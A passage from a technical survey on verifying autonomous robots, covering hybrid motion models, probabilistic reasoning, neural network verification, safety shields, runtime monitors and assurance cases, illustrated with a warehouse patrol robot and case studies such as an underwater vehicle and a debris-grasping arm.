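Bourbouh and colleagues avoided translations between tools where they could and connected their results in an assurance case. They argue that translations are hard to get right and that anyone who relies on one must also justify it. They describe much of the work of linking the results as ad hoc, and their four experts checked by hand whether the models in different tools described the same rover. They proved that the planner's routes avoid known obstacles on a grid of any size. But they had no formal model of the vision component that finds the obstacles, so they could not prove that the rover avoids collisions. The assurance case can record both the proof about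 the planner and the lack of one for the whole rover.

These designs weaken the claim that results cannot be combined without one semantics for every notation. The sensor and planner teams only have to agree on what e means, and neither needs to know how the other represents its software. The claim is stronger for components that interact closely, such as a planner and a motor controller that differ in how they treat a hazard during a turn. A contract could rule out the mismatch, but it would have to specify what each component does with an event at every moment, which would amount to much of a common timed semantics. It makes sense to use a common semantics for closely connected software, and contracts where components exchange a few well-defined values.

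In another set of slides, also titled *Evidential Tool Bus*, Rushby separates "logic doubts", which formal verification can remove, from "epistemic doubts", which remain afterwards. A common semantics can settle whether the robot's safety follows from a sensor error below 0.2 metres, but there is still an epistemic doubt about whether the error stays that low in dust or on a wet floor.

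## Physical motion, uncertainty and learned components

A state machine can show that the patrol robot is braking, but not how its speed falls, how likely its wheels are to slip, or whether a shape in the camera image is a person. Engineers need other mathematics for these questions, and some of what they need for the camera has not been developed yet.

### Motion over real numbers

A hybrid model, like those that Lestingi and colleagues use for people and robots, gives each mode its own differential equations and changes mode when a condition becomes true. For the patrol robot and a stationary box, let d be the distance between them, v the speed and B the braking rate:

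| Mode | Distance d | Speed v | The mode ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | Falls at the rate v | Constant | A decision finds d below the braking threshold |
| Braking | Falls at the rate v | Falls at the rate B | v reaches zero |
| Stopped | Constant | Zero | Somebody removes the box |

As in the earlier braking proof, the threshold must be at least vT + v²/(2B). With a decision every 0.1 s and B = 0.5 m/s², that is 0.1v + v² metres.

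Suppose the programmer stores only three thresholds: 0 metres for a robot at rest, 0.3 metres for 0.5 m/s and 1.1 metres for 1 m/s. The software rounds the measured speed to the nearest of these speeds. A model checker whose model contains only the three speeds finds no collision, because each threshold is exactly right for its speed. But at 0.7 m/s the software rounds down to 0.5 m/s and brakes only when the box is less than 0.3 metres away, although the robot needs 0.56 metres to stop. It hits the box at 0.44 to 0.51 m/s, depending on when it makes its next decision.

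In a theorem prover, the engineer must prove that the threshold is long enough for every real speed from 0 to 1 m/s. The proof fails wherever the software rounds down. If the software rounds up instead, the proof is short because the required distance grows with speed, so a threshold long enough for 1 m/s is also long enough for 0.7 m/s. The same argument justifies the finite search, since the three speeds now represent all the others. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe this as a common way to verify physical systems, in which one builds a finite model that represents the infinite one and then searches it.

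Some equations of motion have no closed-form solution, and engineers often know the values in them only roughly. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. The set may also include states the system can't reach, but if it contains no unsafe state, the system is safe (Johnson, 2024, *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*). Suppose the patrol robot's speed is between 0.9 and 1 m/s and its braking rate is between 0.45 and 0.5 m/s². It then travels between 0.81 and 1.11 metres before it stops, so it can't hit a box 1.25 metres away. A less precise calculation might give an upper limit of 1.3 metres and fail to prove this.

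### Randomness and ignorance

Specialists call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance, such as whether a wheel slips on the next turn, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, such as when the software may not know which aisle the robot is in. Further measurements can reduce uncertainty about the aisle, but they do not make the wheel any less likely to slip.

The probabilistic junctions in RoboChart represent chance. They cannot represent ignorance, because that requires a way to update beliefs after new evidence. Ye and colleagues provide one in their probabilistic version of UTP, where programs are still relations between states before and after a run. A bracket turns a relation into a number: [r] is 1 if r holds and 0 if it does not. A robot that moves one place left or right on the toss of a fair coin becomes

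½[x′ = x − 1] + ½[x′ = x + 1]

Running two programs in sequence multiplies their probabilities and adds up the results over all intermediate states. Learning from evidence multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the evidence in that state, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

In one of their examples, a robot is in a circular room with three positions, with doors at positions 0 and 2 and a blank wall at position 1. The sensor is four times as likely to be right as wrong. At first, each position has probability 1/3. When the sensor reports a door, the positions get weights of 4, 1 and 4, which rescale to probabilities of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9.

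| Step | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sensor reports a door | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Robot moves one place right | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Sensor reports a door | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Robot moves one place right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Sensor reports a wall | 1/18 | 8/9 | 1/18 |

These moves always succeed, so the probabilities in the table reflect only ignorance. If the wheels instead slipped on one move in ten, leaving the robot where it was, the same calculation would give probabilities of about 0.44, 0.41 and 0.14 after the first move. These would reflect both ignorance and the chance of slipping.

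Ye and colleagues carried out the proofs in Isabelle, so some results cover infinitely many cases. For example, they proved that a program that flips a coin until it lands heads needs 1/p flips on average, for every non-zero probability p of heads. While proving a result about dice, they found a mistake in an earlier pencil-and-paper calculation. Continuous distributions were still future work in 2023, so the theory could not yet describe a robot whose position could be any point on a warehouse floor.

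The 8/9 figure depends on a model that assumes the room matches the map and the sensor's errors are independent. Another example from the same work shows how much independence can matter. A disease affects 0.2% of people, and a test detects 89% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. After one positive result, the chance of having the disease is 3.4%. After two, it is 38.8% if the tests' errors are independent. A camera that misclassifies a poster as a person will probably do so again in the next frame, so the second frame adds much less evidence than a second independent test would.

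Beliefs can also cover only the possibilities that somebody put in the model. If the robot has rolled out into the corridor, the probabilities of the three positions in the model still add up to 1. Leahy and colleagues call such omissions "unknown unknowns".

### What a network verifier proves

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units. A common unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Take a single unit with the output

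y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

If x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, then y is between 0.5 and 1.1. If an alarm sounds whenever y exceeds 0.4, this calculation proves that it sounds for all the infinitely many inputs in these ranges. Network verifiers similarly take a bounded set of inputs to a whole network and either prove that every output stays within stated limits or find an input that violates them.

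Computing a network's exact set of outputs quickly becomes harder as units are added, because each unit may be active for some inputs and zero for others. Johnson gives an example with 49 hidden units, where the exact set consists of 1,250 flat-sided pieces. 49 units could produce up to 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, combinations of active and zero units. Many verifiers therefore use looser bounds on the outputs, which are faster to compute but sometimes can't settle whether a property holds.

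For images, the usual property is local robustness. An engineer takes a labelled test image, and the verifier proves that the network's output stays the same under any small change to the pixels. The proof covers infinitely many images, but all of them look almost like the original. It also doesn't show that the output is correct, since a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is robust.

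Proving that a network detects every pedestrian would first require defining the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has about 362,000 digits. These include images of people behind umbrellas, in costume or lit from behind. Nobody has a formula that separates the images with pedestrians from the rest, and such a formula could itself replace the network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists a language for specifying correct perception among the things that researchers still need to develop.

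### Perceiving, deciding and acting

Leahy and colleagues use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" to explain why results about parts of a system are hard to connect. Perceiving concerns sensor signals, deciding concerns what the software concludes from them, and acting concerns motion. Ten feet is about 3.05 metres. The patrol robot travels up to 1.1 metres before it stops, so it has to detect a standing person from 4.15 metres away. The rule then divides into three claims:

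| Stage | Claim | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | If a person stands 4.15 metres ahead, the software believes that somebody is there | Tests on sample images |
| Deciding | Whenever the software believes this, it commands a stop | Model checking |
| Acting | The robot travels at most 1.1 metres before it stops | A proof about motion |

The second and third claims can be proved for the models. The first claim connects a person in the aisle to a variable in the software, and a proof about that variable cannot establish the connection. The wording of the rule obscures this problem, because a robot with a broken camera never sees a pedestrian and so satisfies the rule even when it hits someone.

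Hsieh moves the boundary to make it easier to describe, treating the camera and the network as a single module. One can measure the error in the position this module reports because a car in a lane has a true position, whereas an image has no agreed correct interpretation. Hsieh then replaces the module with a simpler model that allows a range of errors at each position, chosen so that the vehicle stays safe. Simulations estimate how often the real network stays within that range. The resulting assurance combines a proof about the vehicle with a statistical estimate for its perception. Hsieh applied the method to a lane-following vehicle, a farm robot that drives between rows of corn, and a formation of drones.

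### Verifying the whole loop

Much neural network verification treats the network in isolation, as *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes. In a moving robot, each image leads to an action that changes the robot's position and therefore the next image, so safety depends on the whole loop. An occasional misreading may be harmless if the next image corrects it, but a small error that is always in the same direction could steer the robot into a wall.

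*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies the loop by replacing the camera with a second neural network, which generates images from the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as the lighting. The verifier can therefore consider every image the generator produces for a given range of positions and conditions. The requirement is about the vehicle's position and speed, so it doesn't have to define what an obstacle looks like.

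The procedure divides the possible starting states into small cells. It first simulates many runs from each cell to look for failures. If it finds none, it computes the states the vehicle could reach and splits the cell if the result is too loose. As a last resort, it works backwards from the collision to show that the vehicle cannot reach it.

On a benchmark for emergency braking with greyscale images, the best earlier verifier left 38% of the starting states unresolved. The new procedure resolved all of them with the same image generator. It also resolved more than 80% with colour images, for which nobody had previously reported a result. "Resolved" includes cells where the procedure found a crash, so these percentages measure how often the verifier reached an answer, not how safe the vehicle is.

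The generator was small enough to train in under a minute, and it reproduced unseen images more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. The main limitation, which Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, is that the guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the generated images are faithful. If the training images contained no glare from a low sun, the proof does not cover it. Still, a stated range of lighting is easier to question than a claim that the camera works.

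### An underwater vehicle that follows pipes

The Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, applied several of these methods to a small underwater vehicle that follows a pipe on the seabed and avoids obstacles. The vehicle uses sonar instead of a camera and has no GPS. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) specifies that a vehicle of this kind must stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe, where its side-looking sonar works, for the next 30 seconds. Its neural-network controller chooses a new command every two seconds, so the check covers 15 decisions. Verification succeeded only for certain combinations of position and heading, which became assumptions of the result.

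Another network labels each pixel of the sonar image as pipe, seabed or something else. Johnson's group trained one on synthetic images and analysed it on real sonar data. They proved that no disturbance up to a certain size could make it mislabel the images in the test set. Johnson does not give the size, so it is hard to tell whether the result covers disturbances that mud or a school of fish might cause. *Case Study* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2020) used reachability to examine whether a neural-network controller keeps the vehicle away from a fixed object in its path.

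Reachability analysis also runs on board during the mission. In the simulated vehicle that Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy* describes, a program continuously checks whether the commanded heading could lead to a collision or into a forbidden zone. If an obstacle makes the command unsafe, the vehicle makes an emergency stop and then rises straight to the surface. The program analyses only where the vehicle could go next, not the networks. After a thruster failure, it can compute a second set of reachable positions for the weakened vehicle.

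Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, added a network that identifies a failing thruster from its speed and the commands it receives. A monitor assesses how much to trust each diagnosis before the software redistributes the work among the six thrusters. They tested the system in more than 400 simulated runs.

A structured argument connects these results. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports using Goal Structuring Notation, along with bowtie diagrams, which show the causes of a hazard on one side and its consequences on the other. *Model Based Assurance for Autonomous Vehicles* draws a structured argument for a pipe-following vehicle and acknowledges that training data cannot cover every scenario.

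The argument is weak where the vehicle's decisions depend on its perception. The onboard check covers collisions only with obstacles the vehicle has detected, and Stojcsics and colleagues describe a learned component that processes the forward-looking sonar data. If that component misses a rock, the check can be correct about every obstacle on the map and the vehicle can still hit the rock. The robustness proof does not rule this out, because it concerns small changes to known images of pipes. One demonstration also allowed for a position error of only 0.025%, or 2.5 centimetres over 100 metres, which seems very optimistic for a vehicle without GPS.

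### Can a simple layer contain a complex component?

Many engineers would argue that the learned component doesn't need to be verified if a simpler, verified layer can overrule it. The layer lets the component control the system until its next action might be dangerous, then switches to a safe backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes that this check works even for a controller with billions of parameters, because it considers only the effects of the controller's decisions.

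This is especially attractive for robots that use large language or vision models, which are far too big for current verifiers. *From Words to Safety* (2025) observes that work on such robots has mostly focused on completing tasks and paid little attention to explicit safety guarantees. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) proposes a design called FEARL, in which the large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from simple safety sensors, such as laser distances, and chooses the final action.

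The verifier examines only the small network and checks it for every list of numbers that the large model could send, so a certified action is safe even if the large model's output badly misrepresents the scene. Where the verifier cannot certify the network, a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues tested the design on three simulated tasks, including indoor navigation and a four-legged robot outdoors. The tests with the shield had no safety violations and few interventions. The indoor controller also worked on a real robot without further training.

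The guarantee is probabilistic, because the verifier may wrongly certify a small share of the possible inputs. If that share were 0.1% and the robot encountered all inputs equally often, it would act unsafely at most 0.1% of the time. But robots spend much of their time in similar situations. If the most common inputs occur 200 times as often as they would under an even spread, the bound rises to 20%. The tests suggest that the real rate may be far lower, but the theorem does not prove it.

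The safety sensors set another limit. The indoor robot measures distance along 11 laser rays across a half-circle. If the rays are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 31 centimetres apart at 1 metre, so a person's leg could fit between them. The outdoor robot's only safety readings are its own position and heading, which are enough to keep it inside a boundary but cannot reveal a child who runs in front of it. The large model might detect the child, but the proof does not rely on its output.

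A layer can also allow for errors in perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the perception component return a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the robot in the circular room could be at position 0 or 2, for example, it may turn only if turning is safe at both. But this guarantee applies to one observation at a time. If each set has a 99% chance of containing the true state and errors are independent, the chance that all the sets do so over 100 observations is only 37%.

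Even a safety layer that detects the danger needs a safe action to take. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with a route planner, a safety system that brakes when the car strays from its path near an obstacle, and a controller that limits steering at low speed to protect the mechanism. Each part is reasonable on its own, but on a sharp turn into traffic the steering limit makes the car drift off its path towards a concrete barrier, and the safety system brakes. The lower speed tightens the steering limit further, so the car can end up stuttering in the middle of the junction. Because a safety layer can help to create a hazard even when it works as intended, engineers have to verify it together with the components it overrules, at least as far as their effects on motion.

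Layers can also be too cautious. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) reports that existing methods for deciding when to switch are known to be overly conservative and can in principle still allow violations. A layer that makes a patrol robot stop at every shadow keeps it safe, but the owner may well turn the layer off.

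The reply is therefore convincing when a simple sensor can measure the danger directly and the robot has a reliable way to avoid it. The patrol robot meets both conditions for boxes, since a laser can measure the distance and stopping is usually harmless. The reply is much less convincing for rules that depend on what things are. A laser cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, or a guard from an intruder, so a layer that enforces such rules needs learned perception of its own. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a single learned filter that accepts safety rules in ordinary language, because changing the rule in an existing filter usually means redesigning or retraining it. A manager could then tell the robot to avoid wet floors, but somebody would still have to show that the filter recognises them.

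## Checking design assumptions while the system runs

Even if no camera can reliably recognise a wet floor, the patrol robot can measure how quickly it slows down. The braking proof assumes a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². If the robot measures a lower value, the assumption has failed and the proof no longer applies. A runtime monitor can check this on every patrol.

### From an assumption to a verdict

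To build a monitor, an engineer writes the assumption as a property and chooses which of the robot's messages count as events. A tool then generates an automaton from the property. Each event moves the automaton to a state whose verdict is true, false or not yet known. Later events cannot change a verdict of true or false. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) also divides "not yet known" according to whether the events logged so far satisfy the property.

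*Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022) gives a timed rule for a robot that works near radiation. After a reading above 250 at a waypoint, the robot should leave in less than 10 seconds. The automaton needs one state for normal operation, one for a robot that has to leave, and one for a broken rule. A clock starts at each high reading. Suppose the log runs as follows:

| Time (s) | Event | Clock (s) | Verdict |
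|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | Robot sets off for waypoint 0 | – | Not yet known, satisfied so far |
| 18.0 | Radiation reads 257 at waypoint 0 | 0 | Not yet known, robot has to leave |
| 26.0 | Robot leaves waypoint 0 | 8.0 | Not yet known, satisfied so far |
| 40.0 | Radiation reads 262 at waypoint 1 | 0 | Not yet known, robot has to leave |
| 51.0 | Robot leaves waypoint 1 | 11.0 | False |

The robot broke the rule at 50 seconds, but a monitor that reacts only to events reports it a second later. If the robot had broken down at waypoint 1 and sent no more messages, such a monitor would never report the failure. The monitor needs its own clock or a regular event like `tock`.

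*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is also only as good as the link between physical states and events. Suppose the patrol robot's software sends `stopped` when the wheels stop turning. On a wet floor, the wheels may lock while the robot keeps sliding, so the monitor would record a successful stop just before the robot hit the box.

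### What watching cannot settle

A monitor receives only a finite part of one run. Whether that is enough for a final verdict depends on the property:

| Property | Can a log show that it is true? | Can a log show that it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never hits a box | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually reaches its dock | Yes | No |
| The robot stops within three seconds of every hazard | No | Yes |
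| The robot eventually stops after every hazard | No | No |

The last property is the patrol robot's original stop rule. Without a deadline, the rule cannot be refuted or confirmed from a log, because a robot that has not stopped might still do so, and one that has stopped might ignore the next hazard. The rule is therefore not monitorable, although a model checker can verify it. Adding a time limit makes violations detectable, but a proof of the original rule does not establish that the robot meets the limit.

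Farrell and colleagues also use an event that marks the end of a run. When it arrives, "satisfied so far" becomes true and "violated so far" becomes false. This suits a mission with a clear end but is less suitable for a patrol, because a robot switched off one second after a hazard would fail the rule even though it still had two seconds to comply.

Some properties concern what a robot could do. A model checker can show that the patrol robot can return to its dock from every aisle, but a log records only the routes it took.

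### One description for model checking and monitoring

*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to generate a model checker's environment and a monitor from the same description. In one example, an agent that operates a car's cruise control receives four yes-or-no beliefs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the driver is accelerating, whether the driver is braking, and whether the car has reached the speed limit.

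Without further assumptions, the model checker has to try all 16 combinations of these beliefs at each step. If the engineer assumes that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, 12 remain. The search is shorter, but its result does not cover a driver who breaks the assumption.

Ferrando and colleagues write such assumptions in a small English-like language and compile them into a trace expression, which defines the permitted sequences of events. Let +s and −s mean that the belief "safe" appears or disappears, and let +a and −a do the same for "driver accelerates". Leaving out events that change nothing, the assumption becomes

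N = +s : S

S = (+a : B) ∨ (−s : N)

B = −a : S

In N neither belief holds, in S only "safe" holds, and in B both do. The colon means "followed by" and ∨ marks a choice. The generated environment gives the model checker only the combinations of beliefs that these states represent. The monitor checks real events against the same expression and reports an error if the current state does not allow an event. For example, N does not allow +a, so the monitor reports an error if the driver accelerates when it is unsafe.

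B does not allow −s either. If another car cuts in while the driver is accelerating, the assumption fails even though the driver has done nothing unusual. This is easy to miss in the English version.

With this assumption and one other, the model checker needed 2,947 states instead of 7,378, and about four and a half minutes instead of twelve. The other assumption was that the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit. That seems wrong for a cruise control, which is supposed to reach the limit by itself. The shorter search therefore leaves out ordinary drives in which the driver doesn't accelerate before the car reaches the limit, and the monitor would report an error on the first such drive.

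Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent so that it never overrode the driver. Its safety property now held only if the assumptions were true. In a simulator, they could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe to do so. The monitor logged the violation as an error at the moment of acceleration but did nothing to prevent a crash.

For a simulated Curiosity rover, the model checker ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them, after searching 10,438 states. One assumption was that the rover's mast always opens on command. When Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail, the monitor reported an error as soon as the rover issued its next command, a turn to the right. The assumption sets no deadline for the mast to open, so the monitor would not have reported the failure if the rover had issued no further commands.

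The monitors averaged about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover. These times did not grow with longer logs, up to about 500 events, and memory use hardly changed. The tests ran on a PC with 16 GB of memory, so a real rover's computer would probably be slower.

Engineers can also calculate an assumption rather than guess it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) models everything except the neural network, then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe. A monitor then checks the real outputs against this assumption. Because the assumption is the weakest possible, it rules out only behaviour that could make the modelled system unsafe.

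### Monitors derived from a proof

A simple monitor that checks whether the patrol robot's distance from the box stays above zero would sound its alarm only on impact. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) argue that a monitor for a moving machine should instead check whether the machine still behaves like its verified model. Their method, ModelPlex, derives such a monitor by proof in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Ishii used for Autoware.

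The engineer first proves a statement of the form

A → [α*]S

Here α is one round of control and motion. If the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety condition S holds after any number of rounds. While the robot runs, the monitor compares each measured state x with the next one, x⁺, and checks

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

This means that at least one run of α leads from the old state to the new one. If such a run exists, the safety proof also applies to the new state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains for self-driving cars.

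KeYmaera X reduces the condition to arithmetic before the robot sets off. For a patrol robot that brakes for t seconds without coming to rest, the result would be

v⁺ = v − Bt and d⁺ = d − vt + Bt²/2

If the robot brakes from 1 m/s, it should slow to 0.95 m/s in a tenth of a second. On the wet floor it slows only to 0.97 m/s, so the monitor raises the alarm while the box is still a metre away. But the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the alarm comes too late to prevent the collision unless the robot can steer round the box. A short brake test at the start of each aisle would give the same warning while the robot still had room to stop.

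*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an established way to let a simple controller take over from a complex one. ModelPlex monitors come with a correctness proof and check the physical motion as well as the controller's commands. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026), most runtime verification tools in use are unverified programs, so the correctness proof is unusual.

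Real brakes vary in how quickly they slow a robot, so Mitsch and Platzer allow for disturbance. If the model permits any braking rate from 0.45 to 0.5 m/s², the monitor accepts any speed from 0.95 to 0.955 m/s after a tenth of a second. The safety proof has to cover the same range, so the robot must start braking at 1.21 metres instead of 1.1.

Sensor error is harder to handle, because the monitor never receives the true value. It can only check whether the model allows some set of true values within the sensor's error of the readings. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft has to avoid another that flies at a constant speed, and measures that speed with an error of up to 0.1. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2. If the monitor compares only neighbouring readings, it can miss a slow drift in speed.

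Their solution is to keep the range of true values that fits all the readings so far. Suppose the readings rise by 0.08 each time:

| Reading | Speeds that fit this reading | Speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | None |

Every pair of neighbouring readings passes, but no constant speed fits all four. The other aircraft may have accelerated, or the sensor may be faulty. The safety guarantee assumes that the sensor's error stays within its stated limit, so it does not cover a faulty sensor.

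Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for five case studies. The monitor for a water tank took a few seconds to generate. The monitor for a robot that avoids collisions using imperfect sensors took about half an hour, and its formula had nearly 11,000 operators. This generation happens before the system runs, so the running system only has to evaluate the finished formula.

In simulations of the water tank with imperfect sensors, 94% of the steps the monitor accepted fitted the model. The deviations it missed are not necessarily dangerous, because the method requires the controller to stay safe for every true value consistent with a sensor reading.

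### Grasping a spent rocket motor

Farrell and colleagues combined proofs and monitors to check a robot arm for removing debris from orbit. A depth camera records the nozzle of a spent rocket motor as a cloud of points, and the software chooses the best place to grip it. The arm then closes a two-fingered gripper there and pulls the motor closer. The system was almost complete when verification began.

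They wrote 20 requirements in FRETISH, NASA's restricted form of English. They proved five of them for a Dafny model of the image processing and grasp selection. They monitored eight, including one of the proved five. Three had neither a proof nor a monitor, and the remaining five summarise or refine other requirements.

Some of the formal versions are weak. The software should generate "several" candidate grasps, but the FRETISH version requires only zero or more, which is always true. The Dafny model has to return at least one point after removing those too far from the camera, so if every point is too far away, it returns the original cloud. This makes the proof succeed, but the software would then look for a grasp among points it should have discarded.

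For the monitors, they used ROSMonitoring, a tool for robots built on ROS. The engineer lists the channels and message types to watch in a configuration file. The tool generates monitors that intercept these messages and pass them to a separate program, the oracle, which checks the property. One property was

■(grasp ⇒ near)

where ■ means "at every moment so far". When the gripper grasps the motor, the automaton moves to "violated so far". It returns to "satisfied so far" if the next event shows that the gripper is near the chosen point. Otherwise the verdict is false.

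ROSMonitoring can check messages as they arrive, but Farrell and colleagues used it on recorded logs, so no alarm could affect the arm. The system met all the monitored requirements in simulation, but the monitors reported two violations on a physical testbed with two robot arms. The arm's safety mode kept it from pulling the motor the required 0.3 to 0.5 metres, and the gripper could not always reach the required 180 newtons, its maximum force.

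Farrell and colleagues then loosened both requirements. They set the pulling distance at 0.2 to 0.5 metres, based on similar real cases, and the force at 100 to 180 newtons, based on experiments. The monitors had exposed hardware limits that the simulation left out, but they could not show whether a weaker grip would be enough in orbit.

The requirement gives the pulling distance in metres, but the later discussion gives it in centimetres. The monitor could not detect this mismatch because the log records only a number, such as 0.301, with no unit.

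In a final experiment, they reduced the gripper's force to 40 newtons. The motor slipped out during the pull, and the monitors for force and distance both reported a violation, about 134 seconds after the grasp. In the log, the motor is lost immediately after the low force reading, so even a live alarm would probably have come too late. The monitors can detect this fault, but testing a single fault gives little evidence of how many others they would miss.

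The requirement that the motor be motionless before contact had no monitor. The simulation and the testbed both kept the motor still, but debris in orbit may tumble. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to check the requirement.

A monitor can give earlier warning if it checks a safety distance. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how researchers used ROSMonitoring in a simulated warehouse to check the distance between a person and a robot that hangs from the ceiling. If the required distance includes the robot's stopping distance, the alarm comes while the robot still has room to stop.

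### What to do after an alarm

An alarm should reopen any claim that relied on the failed assumption, but the robot must also act at once. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback works if the controller issues a bad command and the monitor catches it before it reaches the motors. Suppose the patrol robot's planner issues a command to keep cruising at 1 m/s with a box 1.05 metres away. The monitor rejects the command, and the robot brakes instead, stopping 5 centimetres from the box.

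The result for unexpected physical behaviour is weaker. It guarantees safety if the fallback takes over as soon as the deviation begins, but a monitor can detect a deviation only from its effects, after it has begun. The fallback must also be an action that the verified model allows, and on a wet floor the model predicts the effect of braking incorrectly. Engineers therefore have to design and verify a fallback for conditions outside the original model.

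The right response also depends on the cause. Leahy and colleagues distinguish a system that has left its operating limits from one whose model describes those limits wrongly. The car industry calls these limits the operational design domain, which covers conditions such as road type, weather and time of day.

Suppose the patrol robot brakes at only 0.3 m/s². If somebody has mopped the aisle, the robot is outside its limits and should leave or wait for the floor to dry. If its tyres have worn smooth, the dry floor is still within its limits, but the braking rate in the model is now wrong in every aisle. The monitor receives the same readings in both cases. A brake test on a floor known to be dry would distinguish worn tyres from a wet floor, but somebody has to build that test into the robot. Leahy and colleagues call for ways to verify software that identifies the cause of an anomaly, if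 necessary by taking extra actions of this kind.

### Robots that change themselves

A self-adaptive robot changes its own behaviour when conditions change. After a failed brake test, the patrol robot might set its braking rate to 0.3 m/s² and reduce its speed to 0.78 m/s. The braking proof still applies, so the robot only has to update its braking threshold and its monitor.

If the robot instead learns to swerve round boxes, the old proof does not apply, and the old monitor would report every swerve as a violation. The robot would need a new proof and a new monitor before it used the manoeuvre. If the monitor takes half an hour to generate, it will be too late for a box already in the robot's path. Designers could verify a set of adaptations in advance and let the robot choose among them, but the robot could then adapt only in ways the designers had foreseen.

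Leahy and colleagues suggest that a robot might eventually update its own verification, for instance by running more simulations. Somebody would then have to verify the software that does this.

The RoboSAPIENS project is developing theories and tools for verifying self-adaptive robots. The University of York leads this work, which is planned to take 81 person-months over three years. The plan includes an architectural notation with a semantics based on communicating processes, so that engineers can verify a robot from its parts. It also includes a controlled natural language for operational requirements, measures of uncertainty for deep learning models, and prototype tools. The approach is similar to the Verifiability Node's framework, but is for robots that change after deployment. As with contracts, verifying the parts separately could limit how much must be rechecked after an adaptation.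 The plan reports no results, so it does not show how quickly a robot could complete such a check.

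## Updating the assurance case when the system changes

When a robot changes, some of the evidence in its assurance case may no longer describe it. Continuous assurance means keeping the argument and its evidence valid through design, operation and later changes. To know what to recheck, engineers need a record of which claims depend on which evidence, and many keep this record in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

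### A small argument in GSN

A GSN diagram has its main claim, called a goal, at the top. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is evidence, such as a proof or a test report. Context boxes state the conditions under which a claim applies. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a heating system whose software is safe if its control function is safe, its monitoring function is safe and the two functions are independent. Simulation supports the first goal, testing supports the second and a formal proof supports the third.

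The patrol robot's argument about stationary boxes could look like this:

| Goal | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The robot does not hit boxes in this warehouse | G2, G3 and G4 |
| G2 | The sensor detects every box from at least 1.1 metres | 200 tests |
| G3 | The software commands a stop whenever the sensor reports a box | Model checking |
| G4 | The robot needs at most 1.1 metres to react and stop | The braking proof and G5 |
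| G5 | The brakes slow the robot at 0.5 m/s² or more | Brake measurements |

The strategy under G1 is to argue separately about detecting, deciding and braking. A context box limits the speed to 1 m/s.

Suppose the owner fits a heavier battery, and the brakes now slow the robot at only 0.4 m/s². G5 is now false, and the old brake measurements were taken on a lighter robot. The braking proof under G4 holds for any constant braking rate, so it needs no changes, but it now gives a stopping distance of 1.35 metres. The sensor tests under G2 are still accurate. However, they showed detection only from 1.1 metres, so the team has to run new ones from further away. The model behind G3 contains no distances, so its result stands.

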